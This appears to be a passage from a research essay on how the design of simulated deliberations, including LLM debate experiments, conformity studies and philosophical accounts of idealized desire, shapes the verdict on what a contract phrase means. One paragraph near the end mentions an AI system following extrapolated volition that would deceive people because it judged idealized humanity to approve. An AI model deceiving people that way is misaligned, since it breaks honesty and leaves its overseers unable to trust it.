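Simultaneous turns also have a drawback, because they favour whoever is slowest to yield. GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed a verdict it had reached independently, so its partners made most of the changes. A's stubbornness had the same effect in the averaging example. Sequential turns favour whoever speaks first, so a designer should find out how stubborn the participants are before choosing between the two.

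### Discussion or voting

If so much depends on turns and lists, the participants could vote without a discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) takes up this question. Sachdeva and van Nuenen count Choi, Zhu and Li among critics who think that many such set-ups fail to capture genuine interaction.

Zhang and colleagues found that neither debate nor taking the most common of several independent answers was consistently more accurate. On the logic puzzles, the distilled reasoning model was right 86.8% of the time when they used its most common answer, but only 76.0% after an ordinary debate among copies. For GPT-4o-mini, debate did better, at 87.2% compared with 82.4%.

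The best rule for reaching a decision seems to depend on the question. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), models from the Llama 3 family discussed problems and then decided by voting, by consensus or through a single judge. Consensus worked better when the task mainly required knowledge, while voting and the judge worked better when it required logic. Having every participant draft its own solution first also helped, which is another reason to collect written opinions before anyone speaks. Interpreting "flourishing lives" requires knowledge, logic and values, so it isn't clear which of these results applies.

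Consensus has a further drawback if participants reach it by deferring to the majority. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared 507 people with panels of language models. Everyone judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and most of them, including all the panels, first read a debate between two copies of the same strong model. The model judges on the panels were told to start from either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Each panel had a majority of one, so the researchers could compare the effect of being right with the effect of being in the majority.

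In panels of three copies of one model, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Requiring consensus also lowered these panels' share of correct decisions from 49% to 44%.

The next table covers minority judges on panels that did not have to reach consensus. It shows how often those who began with the true belief gave up the correct answer, and how often those who began with the false belief adopted it.

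| Panel | Gave up the correct answer | Adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges drawn from several models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from several models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones in panels made up of copies of one model, but the pattern reversed in panels of different models, although for panels of three the reversal could be chance. Deliberation raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies became slightly less accurate. The judges on mixed panels also played different demographic profiles, so the gain may not come entirely from using different models.

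Giving copies of a language model different beliefs did not make them deliberate like a diverse group, which is a warning for a designer who plans to have one model play A, B and C. Using a separate model for each signatory might help, but then a signatory could lose because the model playing them was weaker or more compliant. The designer could reduce that risk by rotating the models among the signatories and comparing the verdicts.

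The mixed panels included some newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Carro and colleagues did not test panels made up only of these models, so their results don't show whether newer models conform as readily to copies of themselves.

Discussion did little to improve the people's accuracy either. Among those who went on to deliberate, reading the debate raised accuracy from 52% to 63%, although that gain could be due to chance. Discussing it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes then left accuracy at 62%. The accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote of people's judgments, used instead of discussion, rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Reading the arguments may have helped people more than discussing them. A longer discussion might have helped more, particularly on a question where each participant knew something the others didn't.

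### More rounds and hidden anchors

The experiments so far offer little evidence that order effects would fade if discussions ran longer than four rounds. In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by the fourth round, and their main experiment still showed a large advantage for the first speaker at that point. Zhang and colleagues found that placing correct answers last still helped as they added rounds, and Kaesberg found that longer discussions reduced performance. But these models had short problems and no way to gather new evidence, so they may have run out of useful things to say.

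Longer deliberation could also move opinions outside their initial range. In DeGroot's averaging model, opinions always stay within that range, but Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, often saw language models leave it. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, and each gave a probability to every disease it considered. For five more rounds, each copy read one neighbour's previous answer and revised its own. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, a copy's probability for the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although no copy had started that high.

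They explain this with a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps pulling a participant whatever the others write. If x_i is participant i's current probability for some answer, x_j the neighbour's and b_i the anchor, then

x_i(new) = x_i + α(x_j − x_i) + β(b_i − x_i).

The number α is the strength of the pull towards the neighbour, and β the strength of the pull towards the anchor. When β is zero, this is an averaging model. Pokharel and Dantu estimated α, β and the anchors from the changes in the models' answers.

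Such an anchor could replace the signatories' opinion with the language model's. Suppose one model plays A, B and C, and the designer instructs all three to start with a probability of 0.2 that some piece of software feels anything. If the model's anchor is 0.9 and β is 0.34, the researchers' average estimate for Llama, the gap to the anchor shrinks by 34% each round. After five rounds, all three would be at about 0.81, even though they never disagreed. The procedure would still get a perfect score on a test that varied only the order of speaking, because the order made no difference.

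The evidence for anchors is thin. Pokharel and Dantu tested whether the numbers estimated from some runs could predict the changes in another run. For Llama, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation, compared with about 5% for simpler rules. For Qwen3-32B, it did no better than those rules, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. The study covers only ten cases, each run three times per model. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred the anchors from the models' answers and did not find them inside the models.

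Other processes, such as the pooling of independent arguments described earlier, could also move opinions outside their starting range. Every copy in this experiment saw the same symptoms, so there was less to pool, but a neighbour's explanation could still have included something a copy had missed. Designers could test for anchors directly by starting the same participants from different opinions and checking whether their opinions drift to the same point.

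### Do role-played participants change their minds as people do?

Most of the models in these experiments did not represent specific people. A model of a signatory would have to reproduce how that person responds to arguments as well as their initial beliefs. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected data for testing whether models can do this from 2,788 people in 697 groups of four, recording the messages they exchanged and their private opinions before and after the discussion. Language models then played the participants.

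Models given only instructions agreed with one another too quickly and converged more than the people had. Further training on human discussions made the models' opinions follow the human ones more closely. Models also did worse when they generated a whole discussion than when they continued one that people had written. Small errors may accumulate as each simulated participant responds to the others' inaccurate messages, so a very long deliberation could end up far from anything the signatories would have said.

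Excessive agreement also makes tests of procedure harder to interpret. If role-played versions of A, B and C settle on y under every speaking order, they may be giving in too easily, and the real signatories might have gone on disagreeing. A designer could compare how often the simulated participants change their minds with how often the signatories do in real discussions of similar questions.

Models playing a role can fail to correct an assigned false belief after reading a debate. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, one model instructed to hold a false general belief answered correctly 13% of the time before reading a debate and 8% afterwards. It may have treated the belief as part of a role to maintain rather than an opinion it could revise. Another model given such instructions improved from 4% to 20%. Human participants improved from 41% to 58% on average, but those figures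 include people who began with a true belief, so the comparison is not direct.

Training on records of real discussions could address both faults, at least for short conversations. A designer could ask each signatory for years of letters and records of their meetings and changes of mind, then train their model on these. But there are no human records to train the model on, or check it against, for the later centuries of a simulated deliberation.

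## The choices made by whoever designs the environment

Even if the signatories have faithful models of A, B and C, a fair briefing and a sensible speaking order, the designer still has to build an environment for the participants to think in. In the discussion *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano calls his method "explicit" extrapolation, which means seeing what a person would actually do in a particular "favorable" environment. Somebody has to decide what counts as favourable before the participants have decided anything. More time, more company and more knowledge can each help some values more than others, even though all three sound like improvements.

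### Settings with no neutral default

Nobody has run such a deliberation, so predicting which way each setting would push A, B and C is partly guesswork, though the mechanisms are easier to describe.

A deadline favours positions whose arguments are ready on the first day. A can already point to the records and argue that the signatories had human beings in mind. B's case for y depends on a science of felt experience that the participants may need decades to build, if they can build it at all. A ten-year limit therefore probably favours A, and B has a chance if the participants have a thousand years.

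Instead of picking an end date, the designer could stop the deliberation once opinion has been stable for long enough, but this favours views whose holders rarely reconsider. Suppose the deliberation ends after fifty years without a change of mind. A group that has settled on x and reopens the question with probability 2% a year has a 36% chance of getting through the fifty years. A group that has settled on y, but keeps checking new evidence and reopens the question with probability 10% a year, has a chance of about 0.5%. On any one attempt, x is about seventy times as likely to last as y because its holders are less curious.

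Isolation protects participants' existing beliefs, along with any good ideas that the others would have laughed at. Contact spreads ideas, especially those that are easy to repeat or that make the speaker look clever. Constant conversation may help C, who wants a boundary that anyone can check, because that idea is easy to explain. B's view may spread less easily, since understanding it could take a long private effort.

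The designer also chooses how much contact the simulation has with the outside world. *Habermolt* (2026) concerns AI representatives that deliberate for absent people, and it treats each person's ability to inspect and correct what their representative said as essential. Early on, this would let C correct a bad model of C. But if, after eighty years, the modelled C has been persuaded to accept y by arguments the living C has never heard, the living C might see only a mistake and correct it. A right of correction therefore favours the signatories' present views.

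Copying a participant matters most if the copies vote. With one copy each of A and B and three of C, the copies of C can win any majority vote by themselves. Copies add weight even without a vote. In the earlier averaging example, equal weights gave non-human minds half of the reserve. With three copies of C, that share would rise to 70%.

Letting participants decide how many copies of themselves to make would favour those with the fewest scruples. B and C hold views on which a modelled mind may well matter morally, so they might hesitate to create a thousand of them and switch them off afterwards. A would have no such reason to hesitate if A thinks that only biological humans matter. Giving each signatory a fixed number of copies avoids this problem, but the designer then has to decide whether a country that signed once gets the same number as a single person.

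Some knowledge comes from experience, so the designer's choices about access to knowledge go beyond balancing the opening briefing. If participants can spend a year with the senses of a bat, other creatures' pleasure and pain will be vivid to them. This helps B, because an unfelt preference can't be made vivid in the same way. B loses that advantage if participants can only read.

AI advisers would help participants without expertise to catch up, so banning them would favour a participant who has spent thirty years studying neuroscience. Allowing them would favour positions that an adviser can turn into explicit arguments, as well as positions that its training inclined it towards. If everybody used the same adviser, they would also get the same blind spots from it. After a century, participants might not be able to tell which of their convictions came from the adviser.

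If the designer bans self-modification, participants keep their human boredom, memory and loyalties. They will probably stay closer to x because they can't outgrow their partiality to humans. If the designer allows changes, the ones that nobody undoes accumulate. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance per year of removing their own capacity for doubt about some subject. After three hundred years, about 95% of them will have done it. This helps any view that encourages its holders to protect it from criticism. Allowing only reversible changes may not help much, because someone who has removed their capacity for doubt could restore it but no longer sees any reason to.

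The designer must also decide what happens if the participants never agree. If the phrase keeps its narrowest meaning, x, A can win by refusing to compromise. If the phrase lapses and binds nobody, all three have a reason to settle, since each prefers any interpretation to none. The most patient of them will probably do best. A lottery removes A's certainty of winning by stalling, but it could select the meaning that two of the three like least. Dividing the reserve among the three interpretations suits participants whose goals can be achieved in proportion to the money spent, but not someone who thinks any spending on unfeeling software is an outrage.

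### Bargaining over procedure

Before they signed, A, B and C could work out that ten years of deliberation would produce x, a thousand years would produce y, and a certain AI adviser would lead the group to z. They would then rank the procedures as they rank the verdicts, with the same cycle, and whoever set the agenda for choosing a procedure could decide what "flourishing lives" means.

More realistically, the signatories would know only that a procedure makes some verdicts more likely. Suppose each signatory values their favourite interpretation at 10 points, their second choice at 6, their last at 2, and a failure to agree on any procedure at 0. They are choosing between a procedure that lasts ten years and one that lasts a thousand. The longer one is worth an extra point to everyone, whatever the verdict, because it catches mistakes in how to carry out the verdict.

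At first they have no idea how length affects the verdict, so they treat all three interpretations as equally likely either way. Then somebody publishes a convincing study. It puts the chances of x, y and z at 60%, 30% and 10% after ten years, and at 10%, 60% and 30% after a thousand. A's expected value for ten years, for instance, becomes

0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.

| Signatory | Ten years, before the study | Thousand years, before the study | Ten years, after the study | Thousand years, after the study |
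|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

Before the study, everybody prefers a thousand years. Afterwards A prefers ten, and if the choice of procedure requires unanimity, A can block an option that is better for the other two and for all three in total. Economists have made the general point about constitutions since at least 1962, when James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* that people agree on rules more easily when they can't tell which side of later disputes they will be on.

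The signatories might still reach a deal after the study. B gains 4.2 points from the longer term and could give A a concession worth 2. That would leave A with 8.2 and B with 7.0, and both would do better than with ten years. But B needs something to offer, and the concession would in effect be made in exchange for a better chance of y.

Measuring procedure sensitivity, as advised earlier, therefore involves a trade-off. The signatories can use the measurements to spot a biased procedure, but each can also use them to work out which procedure to push for. A private study would be worse. If only A had seen the results, A could propose ten years on the ground that long simulations are expensive, and B might agree, expecting to lose one point when it would really lose 4.2.

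The signatories could reduce the problem by agreeing on how to choose the procedure before publishing the studies. Under the strictest version, they would have to accept a procedure even if the studies showed a large bias. If they kept the right to reopen the choice, the bargaining would start again.

### Letting the participants redesign their environment

A designer uncomfortable with these choices could leave them to the participants, who would start in a rough first environment and vote from time to time on changes to the term, the advisers, the number of copies or the voting rule. Yudkowsky similarly allowed CEV's first process to rewrite itself. *Normative extrapolated volition* illustrates the appeal with someone who defines an AI system's goal as "liberal democratic values". After more discussion, they would predictably want to adjust the definition, and they would not want to be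 stuck with an off-the-cuff version a million years later.

In the comments on his post *Why we need a theory of human values*, Stuart Armstrong argued that indirect normativity cannot serve as a definition of human values because we can already see ways for it to fail. For example, social pressure inside the simulation might go bad, or an ideal environment might twist people in ways that nobody can yet predict. A commenter answered that the simulated people can see these dangers too. They could develop a theory of what goes wrong, quarantine parts of the process and examine them from outside. If this worked, it would prevent any failure that we can foresee and that someone could fix by noticing it.

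Armstrong called passing problems to wiser versions of ourselves an almost fully general counterargument, since it can be used on every problem. He pointed out that he had thought of some of the problems himself, and that idealized people who were not him might miss them or notice them only after altering themselves. Including many different people would make it more likely that somebody noticed, but it would also increase the risk from social dynamics. Another commenter took a middle position, arguing that we need to give the participants a core set of considerations from which they could work out the rest.

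The middle position seems the most reasonable. Participants can propose written opinions if they know about anchoring on the first speaker, but otherwise they might not see the need. Somebody still has to choose the core set, however, and participants are unlikely to repair a flaw in it that keeps them from recognizing flaws.

Defenders of redesign mostly hope that the starting point will stop mattering. In another online discussion, Christiano described his approach to indirect normativity as letting reflection continue until we expect it to have converged adequately. But in one of several simple models of people he offered there, people have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and these conflicting preferences develop in a path-dependent way as people reflect. So he treated convergence as something to look for and did not claim that human psychology guarantees it.

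Some recent writers on AI doubt that we should aim for convergence. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept one another's rational arguments and discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. It replies that people actually have the rich and particular morality of their own culture. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint, and its target is a messy collection of actors with many different goals. These are reasons not to rely on convergence, but they don't prove that A, B and C would fail to converge on the much narrower question of what one phrase in their agreement covers.

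The first environment can still affect a group after a redesign, depending partly on how settled the participants become. Suppose the designer puts one copy of the group in a busy forum and another in near-solitude, and each copy has a 10% chance of switching to the other arrangement at each revision. The gap between the two copies' chances of living in a forum starts at 100 percentage points and shrinks by a fifth at each revision, to about 1 point after twenty. But people get used to how they live, and if this halves the chance of switching after each revision, the gap never falls below about 65 points.

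A rule can also survive because the group must use it to decide whether to replace it. Suppose seven participants in ten want majority voting and three want consensus. If the designer starts them with majority voting, a motion to adopt consensus fails by seven votes to three, but if the designer starts them with consensus, the three can block majority voting forever. Since either rule would survive, its survival doesn't show which rule the group should have had.

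The same thing can happen without any vetoes. Participants who spend a century in the forum may sincerely value open argument above everything else and keep the forum, while those who spend a century alone may value independent judgement and keep their distance from one another. Each group would endorse the process that shaped it and, if an outsider asked, would say that its environment had been favourable.

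A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* thought that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment, especially on which status games they are playing. The commenter worried that some of those games may lead people to want to freeze their views against further change and reflection. If participants in such a game could redesign their environment, they might vote to ban the arguments that could free them from it. They might also freeze the results of value drift, a gradual change in values that nobody has good reasons for.

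A designer could set some rules that participants cannot change. *Position* (2026) argues for a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even people's extrapolated wishes may not override, because these are preconditions for success at almost any goal. The floor would forbid deception even where an AI system following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would deceive people because it had concluded that idealized humanity approved of a benevolent deception. In a simulated deliberation, a similar floor could stop participants from forging the archive or lying to one another, but it would not stop an honest and competent majority from closing a question too early.

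Another safeguard would be to keep a set of copies in the original environment and let them veto any redesign. They would notice if the main group had become strange. But they might also veto real progress, since they would not have done the centuries of thinking behind it, and their veto would favour the signatories' starting views, as a right of correction does. A less restrictive version would let the copies delay a change and demand an explanation, but not block it permanently.

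### Running many deliberations and keeping what they share

A designer who can't find one neutral procedure could use many, running the deliberation a thousand times with different orders, agendas and groupings of participants. The verdict would include only what all the runs had in common. Suppose 61% of runs choose y (any mind with felt experience), 39% choose z (any agent with preferences), and none choose x.

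With a thousand runs, the margin of error on the 61% is about 3 points, so y's lead is not a matter of luck. But several reasonable rules for combining the runs give different answers:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the most common verdict | y |
| Require 75% of the runs | No verdict, so the fallback applies |
| Draw one run at random | y with probability 61%, z with probability 39% |
| Include whatever every run includes | Minds that both feel and have preferences |
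| Include whatever any run includes | Everything that feels or has preferences |

The fourth rule comes closest to keeping only the conclusions that the runs share. It settles that a being need not be human and that a mind with both feelings and preferences counts. But the result is narrower than any single run's verdict, because it leaves out agents that have preferences but no feelings, and any minds that have feelings but no preferences. A might like this rule best of the five, although no run chose A's interpretation.

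Requiring unanimity across runs has a technical advantage when the runs cover many linked questions. If each run's findings are consistent, the findings shared by all runs must be consistent too, whereas findings shared by only most runs may be inconsistent when taken together. But fewer findings are unanimous as the number of runs grows. A conclusion with a 99.9% chance of appearing in any one run has only a 37% chance of appearing in all of a thousand runs. The designer would have to lower the threshold to, say, 95% of runs, and would then lose the guarantee of consistency.

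The designer also decides which procedures to include and how much weight each one gets. Suppose half of the thousand runs allowed discussion and half kept the participants apart until a final vote. Groups that held discussions chose y 80% of the time and groups that were kept apart chose it 42%, which gives the overall 61%. If fewer than about 21% of the runs had allowed discussion, z would have been the most common verdict. Now suppose the designer added a third kind of run, with AI advisers, in which y won 20% of the time. If all three kinds were weighted equally, the share for y would fall to 47% and z would win.

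Equal weights are not neutral here, just as equal minutes were not neutral in the briefing. A designer can double the weight of discussion by splitting it into "morning discussion" and "evening discussion" and counting them as two procedures. The designer could use a second simulated deliberation to set the weights, but that deliberation would also need a procedure.

Armstrong describes a similar difficulty with learning what a person values. We can look at what they choose, what they say they want, what they regret, or what they would want after extrapolation, and in everyday situations these mostly agree. He compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature all give the same information. In a town with more varied weather, the readings would no longer always match. An AI system could likewise create situations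 so unusual that the methods give different answers, and we would then need another method to choose among them. Armstrong concludes that this requires a theory of what human values are, which he admits is hard to find.

The signatories face the same difficulty. With runs split 61% to 39%, the choice of rule determines the answer, whereas almost any sensible weights and combining rule would have given the same answer if 98% of runs had chosen y. Runs are likely to diverge on a question about unfamiliar kinds of software.

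The signatories could each nominate a third of the procedures, so that none of them controls more than a third of the weight. But if they could all predict the procedures' effects, A would nominate procedures that lead to x, B ones that lead to y, and C ones that lead to z. The runs would divide about equally among the three interpretations, and the signatories would have used a vast amount of computing power to reproduce their original disagreement. Nominations are more useful if the signatories make them before anyone has studied the effects, when they have more reason to choose procedures they consider good ways to think.

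Running many deliberations is still much better than running one. The signatories would have learned nothing about the 39% from a single run that ended in y. They can see from the thousand runs that the verdict is contested, and they can find where much of the disagreement comes from by comparing the discussions with the isolated groups. The distance between those two kinds of run is 0.38, so the signatories should argue about the role of discussion and can perhaps ignore the seating plan.

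Using many procedures also limits the effect of any one of them. Changing the speaking order in a single procedure might change its outcome from certainly y to certainly z, but if that procedure is one of a hundred with equal weight, the overall share for y moves by at most one percentage point. To overturn a lead of 61 to 39, a manipulative designer would have to switch at least twelve of the hundred completely. The protection is weaker when the result is close to a threshold, and stronger if the signatories divide the disputed part of the reserve in proportion to the runs, because a one-point change then moves only 1% of that money.

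More runs do not reveal an error that all of them share, such as a poor model of C or a biased AI adviser, and only make the agreement between runs look more impressive. The same was true of the memo that every briefing left out. The designer should therefore vary the parts that seem least likely to matter as well as the obvious ones, and publish a list of everything that stayed the same.

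## Whether dependence on procedure discredits the result

Suppose the signatories adopt y on the strength of the thousand runs, in which y won 61% of the time and z 39%. C, who wanted z, could object as follows:

1. The verdict has authority because it is what the signatories would conclude.
2. What they would conclude varies with the procedure.
3. No procedure is privileged independently of the values in question.
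4. So the verdict's authority rests partly on an arbitrary choice.

The argument doesn't help A, because x won no runs under any procedure. C has a better case, since groups that held discussions chose y 80% of the time, compared with only 42% for isolated groups. But to show that y binds nobody, C would also have to show that any arbitrary choice in how a verdict is reached invalidates it.

### Can anyone take in all the facts?

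Giving people all the facts and seeing what they want is one procedure that seems to have a justification that doesn't depend on anybody's values. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton all defined a person's good as roughly what the person would want for themselves if fully informed. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. The advisor has to know what it would be like to live each of many different lives, and some of that knowledge comes only from experience. If the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier ones change how it experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, an advisor who remembers a first kiss from one life can't experience a kiss in a later life as a first, so the order of the lives determines which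 one first kiss it can sample properly.

The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But its judgments from different lives may conflict, and there must be some way to weigh them. Loeb (1995) largely agreed with Sobel and worried that judgments might keep changing as more information came in. If they did, the answer would depend on when the learning stopped.

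In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern objects that Sobel requires an advisor that never makes a mistake. An agent with almost any moral theory can meet a question it cannot answer, so the same standard would rule out nearly every theory. This is a fair defence of the advisor as a guide. It works less well if the advisor's preferences are what make a life good, because it is then unclear what the advisor could be mistaken about.

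Rosati's own criticism, as Norlin (1995) summarizes it in a review, has two parts. First, a person may not care what their advisor wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Second, Rosati doubts that the advisor is a coherent idea. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and the same is true of a life of determined insensitivity. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference between them.

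Norlin replies that Rosati shows the advisor to be hard to imagine but not impossible. He adds that her arguments leave room for weaker accounts, on which full information means everything the person is capable of knowing. A weaker account seems enough for A, B and C, who need participants to be better informed but don't need them to be omniscient. But somebody has to decide which facts and experiences to give the participants, and in what order.

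### Why improve on what people already want?

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why desires should be idealized at all. Changing the battery in a watch that may be slow makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. Enoch thought that philosophers who define a person's good by idealized desires have a similar problem, because they hold that desires make things good, yet they want to improve the desires first, as if desires could be mistaken about what is good.

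*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) answered that information has a purpose even if nothing is good independently of desire. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, so her desire is for the marriage as she falsely imagines it. A desire based on accurate information is for the thing as it really is, which is a reason to give it more authority.

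Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The person cleanses their palate between flavours, and the testers vary the order of the flavours so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. The testers can do this without any idea of which flavour ought to win. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's example shows that a designer can have a principled reason to treat some effects of order as noise. The same standard is harder to apply to y and z. If participants need an accurate impression of what each kind of life is like, the designer can try to give them one of y, a mind that feels. But there is nothing it is like to be z, an agent that has preferences and no feelings, so the designer has no experience of z to give them. C could fairly complain that such a test partly decides the question in advance.

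### Choosing among possible selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took these doubts further in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values. He imagined a version of himself with full information, which might require a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate mirrored machines that compute something the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. Galaxy Joe warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became galaxy Joe, just as an altruist might come to agree with egoism after reading a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. In both cases, the later agreement doesn't show whether the person learned something or went astray.

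Carlsmith considered three possible sources of a standard for choosing the procedure:

- The facts alone do not settle matters such as how much weight to give simple principles over strong intuitions.
- A person's present attitudes may conflict, even about how to resolve conflicts. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them by the best rule. Someone may also have good reason to doubt a procedure they now endorse if it would make them give up something they cherish.
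- The attitudes the person would have after idealization lead in a circle, because the procedure has to be fixed first. It is also too easy for a procedure to pass this test, since someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't help, because there is no natural place to stop. If ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years, with other copies checking every step, he can still ask why he shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years. He tentatively concluded that people have to choose which of their hypothetical, idealized selves to trust, and that they partly create their values by choosing. On this view, those selves are advisers whom a person may overrule.

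Carlsmith's argument supports C's claim that no single procedure is privileged, but it doesn't show that all procedures are equally good. He points out that people who disagree about which voting rule to use can still unanimously reject one under which everybody loses horribly. A, B and C would all reject a forged archive or a deliberation among exhausted participants, even if they disagreed about software.

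They could go further and endorse one procedure before it starts. C could not then say that the designer had imposed it, and the choice would reflect what the signatories value in a way of thinking, even if it did not depend on whether they preferred x, y or z. They might still have chosen another procedure if someone else had drafted the first proposal, or if they had known how each one affected the verdict. The choice would therefore remain partly arbitrary, but all three could see this and refuse before the procedure began.

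### Would sensible procedures agree in the end?

C's second premise, that the conclusion varies with the procedure, might be true only of short deliberations. Much moral disagreement comes from disputes about facts, or from mistakes in reasoning that people admit once somebody points them out. Centuries of careful thought should remove a good deal of both. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are worth having.

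Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues against expecting wide convergence. People agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any goal. Once they have plenty of both, they will pursue what they value for its own sake, and they may differ much more about that. They have also done very little moral reflection so far. The essay compares them to two people who have walked only ten metres from the same spot, and so are bound to be close together. If their directions differ by five degrees, they will be less than a metre apart at that point but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles.

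Forethought's main reason for doubt is that ethics has many "free parameters", which facts and logic leave open. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences contain the most happiness. Reflection has free parameters too, such as how far someone will let it move them from their present views. If there are no objective moral facts, it is hard to see why different people would settle all of these the same way. If there are such facts, people might come to agree on them but find them too alien to act on.

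However, the essay's question, whether people would agree on something close to the best possible future, is much more exact than the choice among x, y and z. The two walkers end up miles apart, but if both set off roughly north, they still agree that they are north of where they started. The essay is also mainly about different people, whereas path dependence concerns the same people taking different routes, and their shared starting point and material should make agreement more likely. The runs suggest this too, since every procedure led A, B and C to include some non-human minds, although the choice between y and z remained open.

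Some people would bet on convergence anyway. They reason that if procedures converge, the signatories gain by deferring to the result, and if they don't, no verdict is better than another and the signatories lose nothing. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this makes sense only for people without firm views. A signatory who is confident of a view after careful thought could give up something they think worth fighting for and get only the result of one procedure among many.

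Forethought is more hopeful about partial agreement combined with trade. Suppose A is fully satisfied if a tenth of the reserve goes to humans, while B wants as much as possible to go to non-human minds that feel. If a path-dependent verdict is equally likely to give the whole reserve to humans or to the other minds, A and B can each expect half of what they want. If they agree in advance to give humans a tenth and the other minds the rest, A gets everything it wants and B gets 90%.

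Trade helps less when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. It also exposes people to extortion, because someone can threaten to do whatever the other side hates most. As Forethought notes, the result of bargaining depends on when it takes place, how much power each party has and what happens if they fail to agree. A deal between A and B would reduce what they stand to lose from an unlucky route, but it would be a new bargain, and they wouldn't have found out what "flourishing lives" means.

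### Any acceptable verdict, fairly chosen

Even if sensible procedures disagree, C's conclusion may do little to discredit the result. A country has to set a voting age, and choosing 18 over 17 or 19 is partly arbitrary, but citizens don't usually think this makes the law void. A comment on *Against utilitarianism* takes a similar view of personal choices. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps the two lives are incomparable. Likewise, "flourishing lives" may clearly cover minds with both feelings and preferences but have no settled meaning for agents that have only preferences. In that case, either y or z would be acceptable.

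This answer works best when the stakes are low. C could accept that neither y nor z is a mistake and still ask why B's preference should prevail.

John Rawls described a possible reply in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In what he called pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard for the right result, and a fair procedure makes its result fair. In his gambling example, if people freely make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is just, whoever wins. He contrasted this with a criminal trial, where the right result depends on whether the defendant committed the crime, so even a fair trial can get it wrong. If interpreting the phrase is like gambling in this respect, C has no complaint merely because another run would have led to z.

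Gamblers do have a complaint if somebody loads the dice, and a designer who can predict the verdict under each procedure before picking one is in much the same position as the person who loads them. Rawls also held that people must actually carry out the procedure. The fact that fair bets could have produced a distribution doesn't make it just. If nobody ever runs the models, this is a serious difficulty for a clause that relies on what they would conclude. Murphy (1999) mentions that Ronald Dworkin raised a related doubt about whether the decisions of the imaginary contractors in Rawls's own theory bind real people. Running the simulation would reduce the problem, though the participants would still be models and not the signatories.

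### Error, indeterminacy or consent

How much C's objection matters depends on what makes a verdict right. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's conclusions, variation is evidence of unreliability. Suppose either y or z is correct. If it is y, the isolated groups were wrong 58% of the time. If it is z, the groups that held discussions were wrong 80% of the time. So at least one procedure does worse than a coin toss, but the comparison doesn't show which one. If discussion is a better way to find the truth, the failures of isolated groups are no reason to distrust it. The signatories could look for independent evidence, for instance by testing both procedures on questions with known answers.

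Moral facts might also leave the dispute open because two groups could use the same evaluative word for different properties. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Sharon Street's claim that other communities could have used evaluative words for other properties, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose use is right. Timothy Williamson asks why this should stop both communities from expressing mind-independent truths. If it doesn't, two copies of the group could come to use "flourishing" for different properties after centuries apart, and each could describe its own property correctly. The signatories would then need to know which property they meant when they signed, and they might not be able to learn this through further moral insight.

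If idealized attitudes are instead what makes an interpretation right, there is no independent fact that a procedure could get wrong. When equally good procedures disagree, it is then indeterminate whether y or z is right, and the 61% is not the probability that y is true.

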